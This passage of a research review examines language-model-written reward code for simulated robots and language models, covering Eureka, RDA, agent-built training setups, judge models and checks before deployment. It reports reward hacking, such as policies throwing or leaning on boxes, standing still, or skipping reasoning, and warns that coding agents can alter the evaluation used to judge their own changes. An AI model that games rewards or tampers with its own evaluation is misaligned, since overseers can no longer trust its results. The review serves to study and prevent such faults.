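Component statistics describe only what the reward code measures. If the code has no term for contact, no statistic changes when the robot lets go of the box. Even with a contact term, a push and a throw can produce the same statistics. Suppose one robot walks for 60 steps and then pushes the box with its hands for 40. Another walks for 40 steps, holds the box for 40 and throws it, and the box flies for 20. In both runs the contact term has a mean of 0.4, a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

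Lee and colleagues say Eureka used those three statistics. Their printed prompt mentions values at each step, and those values would have shown that contact ended before the box arrived. GPT-5 would still have had to look for that pattern in a run that counted as a success.

The paper doesn't print Eureka's reward for this task, so the contact requirement may have been missing from the code or outweighed by other terms. Either way, stating the requirement in the prompt was not enough. In DrEureka, by contrast, the main constraints in the safety instruction survived a search that ranked programs only by speed.

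### How RDA reviews a policy

RDA keeps Eureka's cycle of writing, training and revising, but adds a review of the robot's behavior. This automates what human viewers did in the Eureka and Text2Reward experiments. One search works as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads the instruction and the simulator code, looks at an image of the scene and splits the task into subtasks. The package task has seven.
2. It writes several reward programs, eight per round for humanoid tasks and four for simpler ones. Each is a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks.
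3. RDA trains a policy on each program and records three runs of every policy.
4. For each run, GPT-5 receives 20 images and the values of the reward terms over time. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score.
5. RDA averages the scores, keeps the program with the highest average and summarizes the recurring failures.
6. GPT-5 may reword one subtask. It then revises the reward code to address the failures.

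The cycle runs for five rounds. A full search takes 240 to 360 hours of computing on A100 processors for one humanoid task and 20 to 40 hours for a task with a robot arm on a table.

The review uses still images, so it could miss a brief event such as a kick. If 20 images are evenly spaced over a 500-step run, they are about 25 steps apart.

Averaging can also hide a serious violation. A package policy that does six subtasks perfectly and fails the seventh completely scores 0.86. A policy that does four perfectly and gets three half right scores 0.79, so RDA would keep the one with the complete failure. The prompt partly guards against this by instructing GPT-5 to mark all subtasks after a failed one as failed too, unless there is clear evidence that they succeeded.

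### From the torso to the hands

Lee and colleagues publish one round of the package search in detail. The instruction in this round is longer and requires the humanoid to place both hands behind the box, make firm contact and regulate the force it applies. The robot soon sank into a crouch, moved behind the box, leaned its upper body against it and pushed. GPT-5 gave full marks for getting behind the box and for facing the target, and half marks for the other five subtasks, for an average of 0.64.

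GPT-5 concluded that the rewards for moving the box had outweighed the reward for hand contact. It reworded the third subtask, which had asked for both hands on the rear face of the box. The new version required both palms flat on the rear face, with continuous contact. In the revised reward code, each hand gets a score

c = exp(−5d) / (1 + exp(10p))

Here d is the distance in meters from the hand to the center of the rear face. The value p is the hand's position relative to the center of the box, positive on the side facing the target and negative on the side where the robot should stand. The reward for forward motion then becomes

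min(c_left, c_right) × (1 − exp(−v))

where v is the box's speed toward the target, or 0 if it moves away. The code multiplies the reward for getting closer to the target by the same minimum. GPT-5 also raised the weight of hand contact and lowered the weight of forward speed.

Taking the minimum prevents one well-placed hand from making up for the other. If one hand scores 0.36 and the other 0.01, forward motion earns only 1% of its full value. The change also makes throwing less rewarding, because once the box is a meter away from the hands, both scores are below 0.01 and its speed through the air earns almost nothing. But the trace shows no such condition on the success bonus, so a throw that reached the target could still earn it.

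GPT-5 calls this score a "bilateral contact gate" in its notes, but the score measures closeness rather than touch. A hand held in the air 10 centimeters behind the center point scores 0.60, while a palm pressed against the box 20 centimeters to the side of that point scores about 0.36. In principle, a robot that pushes the box with its knees while holding both hands just short of it could earn more than one that pushes with its palms at shoulder width. The simulator code given to GPT-5 lists hand positions but no touch sensors, so closeness may have been the best measure available.

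### Faults that the review left in place

In the same trace, the box stopped close to the target, and the robot stayed pressed against it from about step 312 until the run ended at step 499, without registering a success. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement.

Another possible explanation is that waiting earned more than finishing. The first package reward printed in the paper gives 8 points for success, which also ends the run. Under its weights, a robot that holds the box just short of the target in a reasonable posture earns roughly half a point per step. About 16 steps of waiting would match the bonus, and the robot had nearly 190 steps left. However, the reward terms in the recorded run have different names from those in the printed program, so this robot probably trained on another candidate reward, which may not have had the same flaw.

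GPT-5 did detect this kind of fault in a task where a robot arm has to plug in a charger. The arm hovered in front of the socket, where, according to GPT-5's output, the reward leveled off and left little incentive to push the plug in. GPT-5 then added a reward term that rises steeply over the last centimeter.

The printed package reward also contains an ordinary mistake. One of its terms for standing upright compares the height of the robot's pelvis with 1.65 meters, which seems to be the intended height of the head. If a standing robot's pelvis is about 1 meter high, the term gives less than a ten-thousandth of its maximum. The line runs without an error, but it gives the robot almost no reason to stand rather than crouch.

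### Results on 16 tasks

Lee and colleagues tested both systems on 12 tabletop tasks with a robot arm and on four humanoid tasks. They used each benchmark's own check to determine the success rate. To measure alignment, they used another model, GPT-4.1, to rate from 1 to 5 how well the robot had followed the instruction, based on 50 images per run. They then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

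| Task | Alignment, RDA | Alignment, Eureka | Success, RDA | Success, Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks, average | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks, average | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Humanoid: push a box on a table | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Humanoid: deliver the package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid: open a door and go through | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
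| Humanoid: basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The package task shows the gap between success and alignment most clearly. The two systems succeeded about equally often, but RDA's alignment score was more than twice as high. RDA reached full success within the first two rounds, when its robot was still leaning on the box and alignment was only 0.30. Success scores alone would have given no reason to continue after the second round, but alignment rose to 0.68 by the last rounds.

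The *RDA* project page describes the system as the only method that solves package delivery. That is true only if solving the task includes doing it in the instructed manner.

Both systems did so well on the tabletop tasks that neither could lead by much. Nearly all of RDA's lead comes from two tasks: plugging in the charger, with alignment of 1.00 against Eureka's 0.33, and standing a peg upright, with 1.00 against 0.46. Eureka's robot stood the peg up in every run, so its low alignment score may be another case of reaching the goal in the wrong way, but the paper doesn't describe what the robot did. Eureka did better at inserting a peg from the side, with alignment of 0.88 against RDA's 0.50 and success of 0.99 against 0.67.

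Each result comes from only three training runs, so small differences between the systems are weak evidence that one is better. If one run fails completely and the other two succeed fully, the success rate is 0.67, which is RDA's rate on four of the 16 tasks.

### What the video review adds

Lee and colleagues started with Eureka and added the parts of RDA one at a time to find out which mattered. They averaged the figures over two tasks, package delivery and the charger.

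| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also starts training from the previous round's best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also uses the video analysis | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also splits the task into subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The rise from 0.35 to 0.82 is large, and the video analysis clearly helped, but the average combines two different problems. Eureka's arm never plugged in the charger, so its low alignment on that task mostly reflects failure at the task rather than a forbidden way of doing it. The charger task accounts for nearly two thirds of the total rise in alignment from Eureka to RDA. The package task, where alignment rose from 0.29 to 0.67, is better evidence that the review corrects how a robot moves.

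The value of splitting the task into subtasks is less certain. In the table, splitting raises success from 0.83 to 1.00. But in the per-task results, the full system's success is 0.67 on the charger and 1.00 on the package, which averages 0.83, the same as without subtasks.

RDA also differs from Eureka in two ways, which the experiment doesn't test separately. In RDA, GPT-5 gets a description of what went wrong, and the system ranks programs by how well the robot followed the instruction. The ranking alone might have produced much of the improvement, because a program that makes the robot throw the package can no longer win just by getting it to its destination. An experiment could test this by keeping Eureka's numerical feedback but choosing the best program by video score.

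### Full marks without a basket

The basketball result casts doubt on the judge. RDA's humanoid never put the ball in the basket, yet GPT-4.1 gave it an alignment of 1.00. The rubric's top rating is for runs in which the robot achieves all its goals as intended. Lee and colleagues report that the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from exploring throws at the basket. Eureka's humanoid made the basket in a third of runs but received 0.50. Without basketball, RDA's lead in alignment on the humanoid tasks falls from 0.23 to 0.14.

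The charger task shows a smaller discrepancy of the same kind, with full marks for alignment but success in only two thirds of runs.

The number of ratings is also unclear. Lee and colleagues describe collecting 60 ratings per task, from 1 to 5, and dividing by 5. That method can't give a score below 0.2, but several per-task scores are lower. Every per-task score also matches a multiple of 1/24 after rounding, as it would if six ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and then averaged. The scores may therefore be averages of far fewer than 60 ratings.

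Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the judge because GPT-5 had written and selected the rewards. This is better than letting GPT-5 grade its own work, but two models from the same company may well overlook the same things. The paper doesn't compare the judge's ratings with people's ratings. In *OSCAR* (2026), the same version of GPT-5 that RDA uses agreed with human success labels on 78 of 100 clips of real robots, which gives a rough idea of how such a comparison might turn out. Judging whether a robot moved in the right manner is probably harder than judging whether it succeeded. *RoboReward* (2026) also found that leading models make simple mistakes on robot videos that people catch easily.

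### Selecting by a judge's score

*When the World Is the Test Suite* points out that false positives, failures that a judge rates as successes, do more harm when a system uses the ratings to choose among policies. RDA keeps the program with the highest score in each round, so a policy that the judge overrates has an advantage over one that it rates accurately.

Training directly on a judge's score is riskier. The survey describes an experiment in which training against a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 percentage points, but also failures involving the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised success without a significant increase in such failures. RDA trains its policies on code rather than on the judge's score, and GPT-5 only chooses among at most 40 programs per search, which leaves much less room for exploiting its mistakes.

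When Lee and colleagues increased the number of programs per round from one to eight, alignment rose from 0.46 to 0.84 on the charger and package tasks. This is mildly reassuring, because GPT-4.1's ratings should not have risen so steadily if the larger search had mainly found policies that GPT-5 overrated, unless both models made the same mistakes.

The review also depends partly on the code it is supposed to check. The prompt tells GPT-5 to describe the behavior from the images and then classify success using the reward values. In the package trace, GPT-5 cited the values of a term called "reward_hand_contact" as evidence that hand contact was weak. If such a term measures only how close the hands are to the box, a robot can earn more reward by holding its hands nearby without touching it, and the same values can lead GPT-5 to conclude that it made contact.

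GPT-5.1's rating of a recording can switch between failure and success when only the vocabulary of the instruction changes. This happened in 15.3% of cases on a benchmark of real-robot recordings that the survey describes. RDA rewords subtasks between rounds, so part of a change in score may come from the new wording.

### Force in the instruction and on video

The longer package instruction asked the robot to regulate the force it applied. The first printed reward turned this into a preferred box speed of about 0.4 meters per second and a reward for keeping the box from rotating. In its review, GPT-5 gave half marks for "some force modulation" because the box slowed near the target. Neither the code nor the review measured the force on the box. A robot could strike the box hard at first contact and still push it at the right speed afterward.

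Ordinary cameras don't sense force directly, as *TaF-VLA* (2026) notes, but video contains some clues. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) distinguishes between detecting contact, following changes in force and recovering the actual amount of force. RDA's review tried to do the first two from images and reward values, but a safety limit would need the actual amount.

Even contact can be hard to judge. *FailBench* (2026), which tested 13 systems for detecting robot failures, links their errors to the visual evidence needed to distinguish an object's broad motion from physical contact. The package review had a similar problem, because the box moves toward the target whether the robot pushes it with its palms or its chest.

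GPT-5 had access to one measure of force in the simulator code, the forces of the robot's own motors, but the first printed reward doesn't use it. Lee and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, so they didn't measure how hard a physical humanoid would press on the box or strain its joints under these rewards.

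## Coding agents that build the whole training setup: rewards with too many penalties

In Eureka and RDA, a language model writes only the reward code, and people provide the rest of the training setup. Newer coding agents also decide what the robot senses, which commands it can give and when a run ends. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim et al., 2026) tested several such agents on simulated robots. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a reinforcement learning problem.) The code usually ran, but on the harder tasks most of the robots never learned what the task required. One likely reason is that the rewards included too many penalties.

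### Three measures of success

Each agent received a task description, a file describing the robot, and documentation for Isaac Lab, a toolkit for training robots in simulation. It then wrote the observations, the actions, the reward code and the termination rules, which end a run early if, for example, the robot falls. The agent could use error messages to repair its code, in at most five rounds. Je-Gal and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times per task and counted three things:

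- **Sound formulation.** One researcher, who didn't know which system had produced the setup, compared it with a checklist. A setup also counted as sound if its policy passed the final test.
- **Running code.** The program ran in the simulator without errors.
- **Satisfactory policy.** The trained robot passed at least 16 of 20 test runs.

Two of the tasks were to make a robot walk forward. One robot was the Ant, which has four legs and eight motorized joints, and the other was a humanoid. To pass a test run, the robot had to keep going for 16 seconds without its body dropping too low, and average at least 0.5 meters per second. After the first second, it also had to stay within about 22 degrees of upright and face roughly forward. Unlike a pure speed score, this test checks posture, but it doesn't limit motor torque or impact force.

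| System | Ant: sound | Ant: runs | Ant: policy | Humanoid: sound | Humanoid: runs | Humanoid: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 40% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| ARPG with GPT-5.2 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 40% |

Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Je-Gal and colleagues built ARPG, a system that writes the training setup in stages.

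With only ten attempts per task, the percentages are uncertain. Zero successes in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, and four in ten with anything from 17% to 69%. The gap between code that runs and a robot that works is much clearer. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but no one seems to have published a rerun of these tests with them.

### How caution can pay for standing still

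Je-Gal and colleagues print one of the rewards that Claude Code wrote for the Ant:

R = 2 v h u + 0.8 u + 0.5 h + 0.4 z − 0.3 |v_y| − 0.5 |v_z| − 0.4 j − 4 p − 5 e

Here v is forward speed. The scores are for being upright (u), facing forward (h) and keeping the body at the right height (z). The penalties are for sideways speed (v_y), vertical speed (v_z), jumping (j), a low body (p) and ending the run early (e).

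Every term looks reasonable, but the robot gets the points for posture whether or not it moves, and the points for speed shrink whenever its posture is poor. The next table compares a robot that stands still with one making a first clumsy attempt to walk. The table is based on the assumptions that the three posture scores run from 0 to 1, that the clumsy robot scores 0.8 on each, and that it sways sideways at 0.2 m/s and bounces at 0.3 m/s.

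| Term | Standing still | Clumsy walk at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0 | 0.38 |
| Upright | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Facing forward | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Body height | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Sideways and vertical speed | 0 | −0.21 |
| Total per step | 1.70 | 1.53 |

The clumsy robot loses only 0.21 points to penalties. It loses another 0.34 in posture bonuses and 0.22 because the formula multiplies its speed by two posture scores. Without that multiplication, it would score 1.75, slightly more than for standing. With it, a robot this clumsy has to reach about 0.43 m/s before walking scores higher than standing.

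Falling makes the gap much larger. If the reward code scores 60 steps a second, a robot that stands still for 16 seconds collects about 1,630 points, while one that walks clumsily and falls after 2 seconds collects about 180. The explicit penalty for ending early accounts for only 5 points of that difference. Almost all the rest is reward that the robot can no longer earn after it falls.

A good walk still earns the most. A robot moving at 1 m/s with perfect posture would get 3.7 points per step. Standing still is therefore a local optimum, and training moves past it only if it happens to find a fairly good walk.

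### Does the formula explain the failure?

Je-Gal and colleagues reached their diagnosis by reading the failed setups. They didn't retrain the Ant without the multiplication, and they don't report that any robot stood still. The score of 0% for sound formulation isn't independent support for the diagnosis, because a reward fails their checklist if it credits forward progress only through this kind of multiplication.

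The five-factor reward for DrEureka's robot dog also multiplies speed by posture. Standing still earns about 0.135 points per step. Walking at 0.3 m/s raises the speed factor to 0.183, but a tilt of just 4 degrees lowers the total to 0.129, less than the dog would get for standing still. The dog learned to run anyway, which is a reason to be cautious about using this arithmetic to predict that a robot will stand still.

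One difference is that the dog's reward gives no separate bonus for posture, so standing still earns only 14% of the maximum. The other is that DrEureka's search would have discarded a reward that left the dog standing still. Claude Code could check that its program ran, but Je-Gal and colleagues describe no feedback about how the trained robot moved.

ARPG, the system from Je-Gal and colleagues, doesn't completely remove the trade-off. Its example reward for the humanoid adds up forward speed and subtracts weighted penalties for turning away, leaning, drifting and falling, so standing perfectly still earns 0. If a clumsy robot walks at 0.3 m/s and its penalties total 0.6 before weighting, walking scores higher than standing only if the penalty weight is below 0.5. Three of ARPG's ten humanoid setups ran but produced no satisfactory policy. Je-Gal and colleagues say such failures often come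 from badly balanced weights or mismatched coordinates.

### Termination rules, coordinates and grasping

A termination rule can also be too strict. In one humanoid setup, Codex ended the run whenever any part other than a foot touched something with more than 10 newtons of force, about the weight of a 1-kilogram object. It also ended the run if the body dropped below 0.85 meters, although the test allowed heights down to 0.60 meters. A robot that stumbles and catches itself with a hand therefore never gets to practice recovering.

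The rule is too severe, but a milder version can work. Kim and colleagues' robots learned to walk under a constraint that allowed the same kind of contact on a small share of steps.

Some of Codex's Ant setups had a fault unrelated to caution. The robot sensed its velocity relative to its own body, but the reward was for moving in a fixed direction in the world. If the code calculates the reward from the body-relative velocity, a robot that has turned around still earns full reward for moving "forward".

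When the task was to lift an object, several of Claude Code's rewards gave no credit for lifting until a yes-or-no test detected a grasp. One version gave partial credit for the gripper's opening, but only within 10 centimeters of the object. Other setups ended the run if the object's height fell below 0.25 or 0.32 meters, but did not define height zero. If the object rests near height zero, as the study's test implies, these runs end before the arm can move.

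Rewards can work in stages, though, with each stage unlocking after the previous one is complete. Li and colleagues used such a reward in HARBOR, which also has agents build the whole setup. Its robot arm stacked three cubes in 88.5% of simulated runs, helped by human hints about how to design the stages. Eureka scored 0% with the same language model and time limit.

### Writing in stages and learning from training

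ARPG's agents define the objective first, then the variables, the constraints and finally the reward, so that each part can build on earlier ones. When an agent's reported confidence is low, another agent checks its work against a list. To test the value of writing the parts in order, Je-Gal and colleagues had the agents write them all in parallel. The humanoid code then ran in all ten attempts, up from seven, but only one policy was satisfactory, down from four. On the Ant, the number of satisfactory policies fell from nine to one.

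Je-Gal and colleagues reviewed 60 of the corrections, covering 420 checklist items. These fixed 130 violations but introduced 30 new ones.

A more detailed prompt didn't always help either. Codex produced a sound formulation of the humanoid task in seven of ten attempts with a short description, but in only one of ten with a detailed one. Je-Gal and colleagues suggest that long descriptions may add constraints and distractions. If so, a long safety instruction could also make the formulation worse, but they report only the formulations for this test, not how the robots walked.

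Feedback from training seems to make agent-written code much more successful. In *From Digital to Physical*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built RoboCoach, a system that revises its code using error messages, training statistics and descriptions of rollout videos. On 32 simulated tasks with Gemini 3.0 Pro, the full system had an average success rate of 80%, compared with 40% for a single attempt and 60% for code by human experts. They scored only whether the robot completed the task, so the result doesn't show how safely it moved.

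An agent with this much control can also make the evidence about its own work unreliable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* warns that a change to the reward, the data or the evaluation script can alter the measurement used to judge that change. Je-Gal and colleagues avoided this by setting their pass marks separately from the generated code. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a system for improving policies on real robots, people assess the safety constraints and the automatic success check before coding agents start improving the policy.

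### Telling the model what went wrong

Wang and colleagues, whose grid-world agent walked in circles to collect points, tested a kind of feedback that took less computation. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward, and an agent trained on it for 500 short episodes. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, the system warned Haiku of possible reward hacking. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the agent succeeded less than 10% of the time, it warned that the reward might be too weak. Haiku could revise the reward up to three times before the full training run.

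| Task | No added reward | One attempt | After revision | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Find a way through a corridor with a locked door | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Reach a goal while avoiding lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Revision helped a great deal on the first two tasks. On the lava task, however, the agent did best when Haiku added nothing.

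The warnings may not account for most of the improvement, because the revision prompt also included a general list of common mistakes. With that list and the raw statistics but no specific warnings, success was 87.6% on the key task and 70.7% in the corridor. With the statistics alone, it fell to 68.6% and 11.5%. Wang and colleagues then gave three models the list before their first attempt. Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% and 84.2% on that attempt, and revision raised both to 99.9%. But across the three models and two tasks, revision lowered success in one of the six cases, and none of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

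These warnings would probably catch an Ant that stands still for a high reward, if someone has defined success. Without that definition, they can do harm. On two simulated running and hopping tasks, the system recorded success as 0 throughout because the tasks had no pass mark. Average reward was high, so the warning about reward hacking appeared in every round, and Haiku kept removing useful terms. The resulting hopper scored 525, compared with 882 for one trained equally long on the standard reward. On a real robot, a false alarm like this could just as easily lead Haiku to remove a term that protects the motors.

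Wang and colleagues replaced the faulty rule with one that checks whether reward rises or falls during training. The new rule stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve performance.

### Three bad rewards out of fifty

Rewards for training language models can fail in a similar way. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 rewards for teaching a small model to solve school math problems. They combined each with three fixed rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. They then measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often the answers are right with how often the model gives a readable answer.

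The fixed rewards alone produced an F1 of 0.609, and the best added reward raised it to 0.787. Three others were disastrous:

| Added reward | What the model learned | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, fewer for longer reasoning | To skip the reasoning and guess | 0.059 |
| −1 if the correct answer appears in the reasoning, +1 otherwise | To avoid the correct number while reasoning | 0.105 |
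| 3 points for 100 to 400 characters of reasoning, −1 otherwise | To stop before finishing harder problems | 0.172 |

Ahmadi and colleagues explain that strong penalties, applied whether or not the answer was correct, dominated training before the model had found a good way to solve problems. This explanation fits the second and third rewards fairly well. The first has no penalty in the ordinary sense and gives reward only for correct answers. Its flaw is that it gives the most reward for brevity, which is easier to learn than arithmetic.

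Their explanation is compatible with that of Je-Gal and colleagues, who blame a reward for attaching conditions, because the direction of the condition matters. Rewarding tidy reasoning only when the answer is right makes a secondary goal depend on the main one, while rewarding walking only when the posture is already good makes the main goal depend on a secondary one. The first of the three failures shows that a reward can still go wrong when its condition runs in the right direction.

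Including good rewards didn't protect against a bad one. When Ahmadi and colleagues combined the three fixed rewards with five chosen at random, the five happened to include the one that favors brevity, and F1 fell to 0.047.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping is a way to guide learning without creating loopholes of this kind. It uses a function Φ, called the potential, that rates how promising each state is. At every step, training adds

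F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where s is the old state, s′ is the new one, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The robot earns points for moving to a more promising state and loses them when it moves back.

Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel. With discounting, the additions come to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and s_T is the state after T steps. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy. If the potential of every final state is 0, the first part vanishes, and the shaping changes the total for every policy by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training, so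 a model can keep improving its ratings.

This would remove the Ant's reward for standing still. Suppose forward speed earns 2v with no multiplier, the posture scores become a potential, and γ is 0.99. Standing perfectly upright then earns 0.99 × 1.7 − 1.7, or about −0.02 points per step, while the clumsy walk earns about 0.38, even after its penalties for swaying and bouncing.

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose restricting a language model's influence on the reward to terms of this form. The model reads a description of the current state and rates progress toward a subgoal from 0 to 1, rather than writing reward code, and the system uses that rating as the potential. They argue that even badly wrong ratings can't change which policy is best, unlike errors in rewards from Eureka or Text2Reward. In a three-state example, the best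 policy stayed the same with potentials up to 20 times as large as the ordinary reward.

However, the printed formula rates both the old and the new state against the old subgoal, so its terms may not cancel when the subgoal changes. Suppose finishing a subgoal raises the agent's rating from 0 to 1. If the next step starts from a rating of 0 for a new subgoal, the agent keeps the point. A policy that completes more subgoals could then outscore one that does the actual task better. Rating the new state against the new subgoal would fix this. The three-state example has no changing subgoals, so the problem can't appear there.

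Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that wrong ratings can also slow learning badly. The size of this effect in practice is unknown, because they switched the shaping off in their only training experiment. They did so because running the language model at every step would have taken weeks on the available computer.

The guarantee has a serious safety drawback because it preserves an unsafe best policy just as well as a safe one. In the earlier robot dog example, the dragging gait scored 0.89 per step for speed and the upright gait scored 0.70. If speed is the ordinary reward, a potential that rates torso height adds the same amount to both totals over a full run. It may help the dog discover the upright gait, but dragging still scores 0.19 points more per step.

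A potential can't change which policy is best, so it can't make the upright gait the best policy if it isn't already. A potential that depends only on the robot's state also can't penalize motor effort at every step. Requirements such as keeping the hip off the floor or limiting torque therefore have to go into the ordinary reward or a separate constraint.

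## How reliably faults are caught before a robot is used

Developers need to check that a safety requirement works, whether it is in the reward code or in a separate constraint. They can run the code on made-up data, read it, score the trained policy, compare how the reward and a person rank behaviors, look for signs of exploitation, review video, switch simulators and finally try the robot under supervision. These checks miss different faults, and researchers have measured how many some of the checks miss.

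### Running the code

The check that takes the least effort is to run the reward code before training starts. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, built a system at Sony in which GPT-4o writes rewards for a driver in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The system calls each new function on randomly chosen states and actions. If the code crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and rewrites the function until it runs.

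How often the code crashes depends heavily on the robot and the language model. Yao and colleagues counted how many reward programs ran for the three two-legged robots in AnyBipe:

| Language model | LimX P1 | Unitree H1 | Turin robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 72% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 89% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no result | 97% | 88% |

The Turin robot was the hardest case, probably because nobody had trained it with reinforcement learning before and the prompt could draw on less earlier work. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones presumably write code that crashes less often.

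A crash test only finds faults that stop the program on the states it tries. It can't show whether the code rewards the right thing, and coding agents have often written code that ran without producing a usable policy. Also recording whether each reward term ever changes would be a small, useful extension. In AnyBipe's published example of a feedback exchange, the language model identifies a term that is always 0 and adjusts its scale. The same check would probably have exposed Eureka's misdirected foot penalty, which seems to have almost never applied. The check would need recorded rollouts, though, because a foot sensor reads exactly zero when the foot is in the air, while a randomly chosen number is almost never exactly zero. On random states, even a correct penalty would therefore appear never to change.

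### Reading the code

People are not very good at predicting what a reward will do from its code. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the grid world with food and water that Booth and colleagues had used. Many of the rewards came from the experts in that earlier study. The practitioners could also consult videos of 12 runs, ranked by how good the behavior was.

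Participants picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More than half did no better than guessing. Three people got every choice right, so the task wasn't impossible, but one participant wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

A reward for this grid world has only four numbers. Robot rewards are much longer, so their effects should be harder to predict. But a reviewer can spot some faults, such as a missing term for contact, without predicting the reward's effects. The 65% figure is therefore a better guide to how well people judge the balance of terms than to how well they notice a missing one.

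Language models can also review reward code. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model describe how an expert would do the task, then estimate how likely a given reward is to produce an expert-level policy. The search for a reward combines this estimate with measured performance, giving the estimate less weight over time. The estimate concerns performance, so even an accurate one would not show whether the robot damages its motors.

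### Scoring the trained policy

Several 2026 systems improve on Eureka's search but still choose rewards by task performance, such as forward speed or success rate. RF-Agent arranges reward programs in a tree and explores the promising branches. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reusable reward terms, and *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model different roles, such as inventing new rewards or refining old ones. Each of the three papers covers 14 to 17 simulated tasks, and the main results include no measure of motor torque, impact force or other signs of unsafe motion.

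On the cabinet task, MLREF scores 0.997 and R²E scores 1.000 out of 1, meaning the arm opens the cabinet almost every time. The scores would be the same if the arm pulled hard enough to nearly tear the door off.

MLREF's method of weighting terms may even work against safety. During training, it gives more weight to terms whose reward has a higher correlation with the policy's performance. Suppose a robot uses more torque as it learns to run faster. A torque penalty then becomes more negative while performance rises, so its correlation is negative and it loses weight, even though it is correctly penalizing the extra torque. The weight also depends on the language model's assessment of each term, which could offset this loss. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this case.

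R²E has a role called the Guardian, which looks for problems such as oscillating actions and makes cautious changes. Its purpose is to make training stable, not to review safety. A gentler reward from the Guardian enters the pool of the five best rewards only if its task score beats the lowest score already there. If moving smoothly makes the robot slower, the gentler reward may never enter the pool.

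Fitness scores can also mislead about performance itself. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of MLREF, the reduced versions often chose rewards that did well during the search but worse in the final test. They trained each policy for 20,000 epochs in the final test, compared with 3,000 during the search, so a reward that works well in a short run may not work as well in a long one.

### When a comparison becomes reliable

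Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, studied this timing problem directly. They treat each generated reward as a hypothesis that needs testing during training. Their method, RHyVE, works as follows:

1. Pause training and copy the learner, including the policy and the internal state of the training algorithm.
2. Train each copy for a short time on a different candidate reward.
3. Give all the copies the same performance test and note which reward won and by how much.
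4. Repeat the comparison to see whether the same reward keeps winning.

The copies start out identical, so differences between them should come from the reward or from chance. Wu and colleagues generally call a comparison reliable if the same reward wins at least 75% of the repeats and the 95% confidence interval for its lead is entirely above 0.01.

They tried this with three rewards for the cabinet task. In the table below, A, B and C are the rewards, each entry is the most frequent winner, and bold marks the comparisons that counted as reliable.

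| Training before the test | 50 test updates | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 updates | A | A | A | A |
| 1,000 updates | B | C | **C** | **C** |
| 1,500 updates | **B** | **B** | C | **C** |
| 2,000 updates | B | B | C | C |

Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings are unreliable while the policy is weak and become informative later. The table supports the claim about weak policies better than the claim about later ones. Reward A led every early comparison, though never reliably, and led none of the later ones. But after 1,500 updates, B reliably led in the short tests and C in the longest, and after 2,000 updates no comparison was reliable. The winning shares suggest that each entry is based on only about four repeats.

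Another experiment tested whether it helps to start with an easy reward and switch to one that reflects the task more faithfully. Over eight training runs, the average peak success score was 0.389 with an early switch and 0.215 with direct training, which had no switch. Results varied so much between runs that a difference this large could easily be chance (p = 0.305). Direct training reached 0.339 when it received the extra computing time that the comparisons use. The switch looked more useful at the end of training, when the scores were 0.163 with it and about 0.02 for direct training, with or without the extra computing time.

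When a language model wrote the rewards, the benefit of switching depended on the set of candidates. It raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set and from 0.145 to 0.207 in another, which people had lightly curated.

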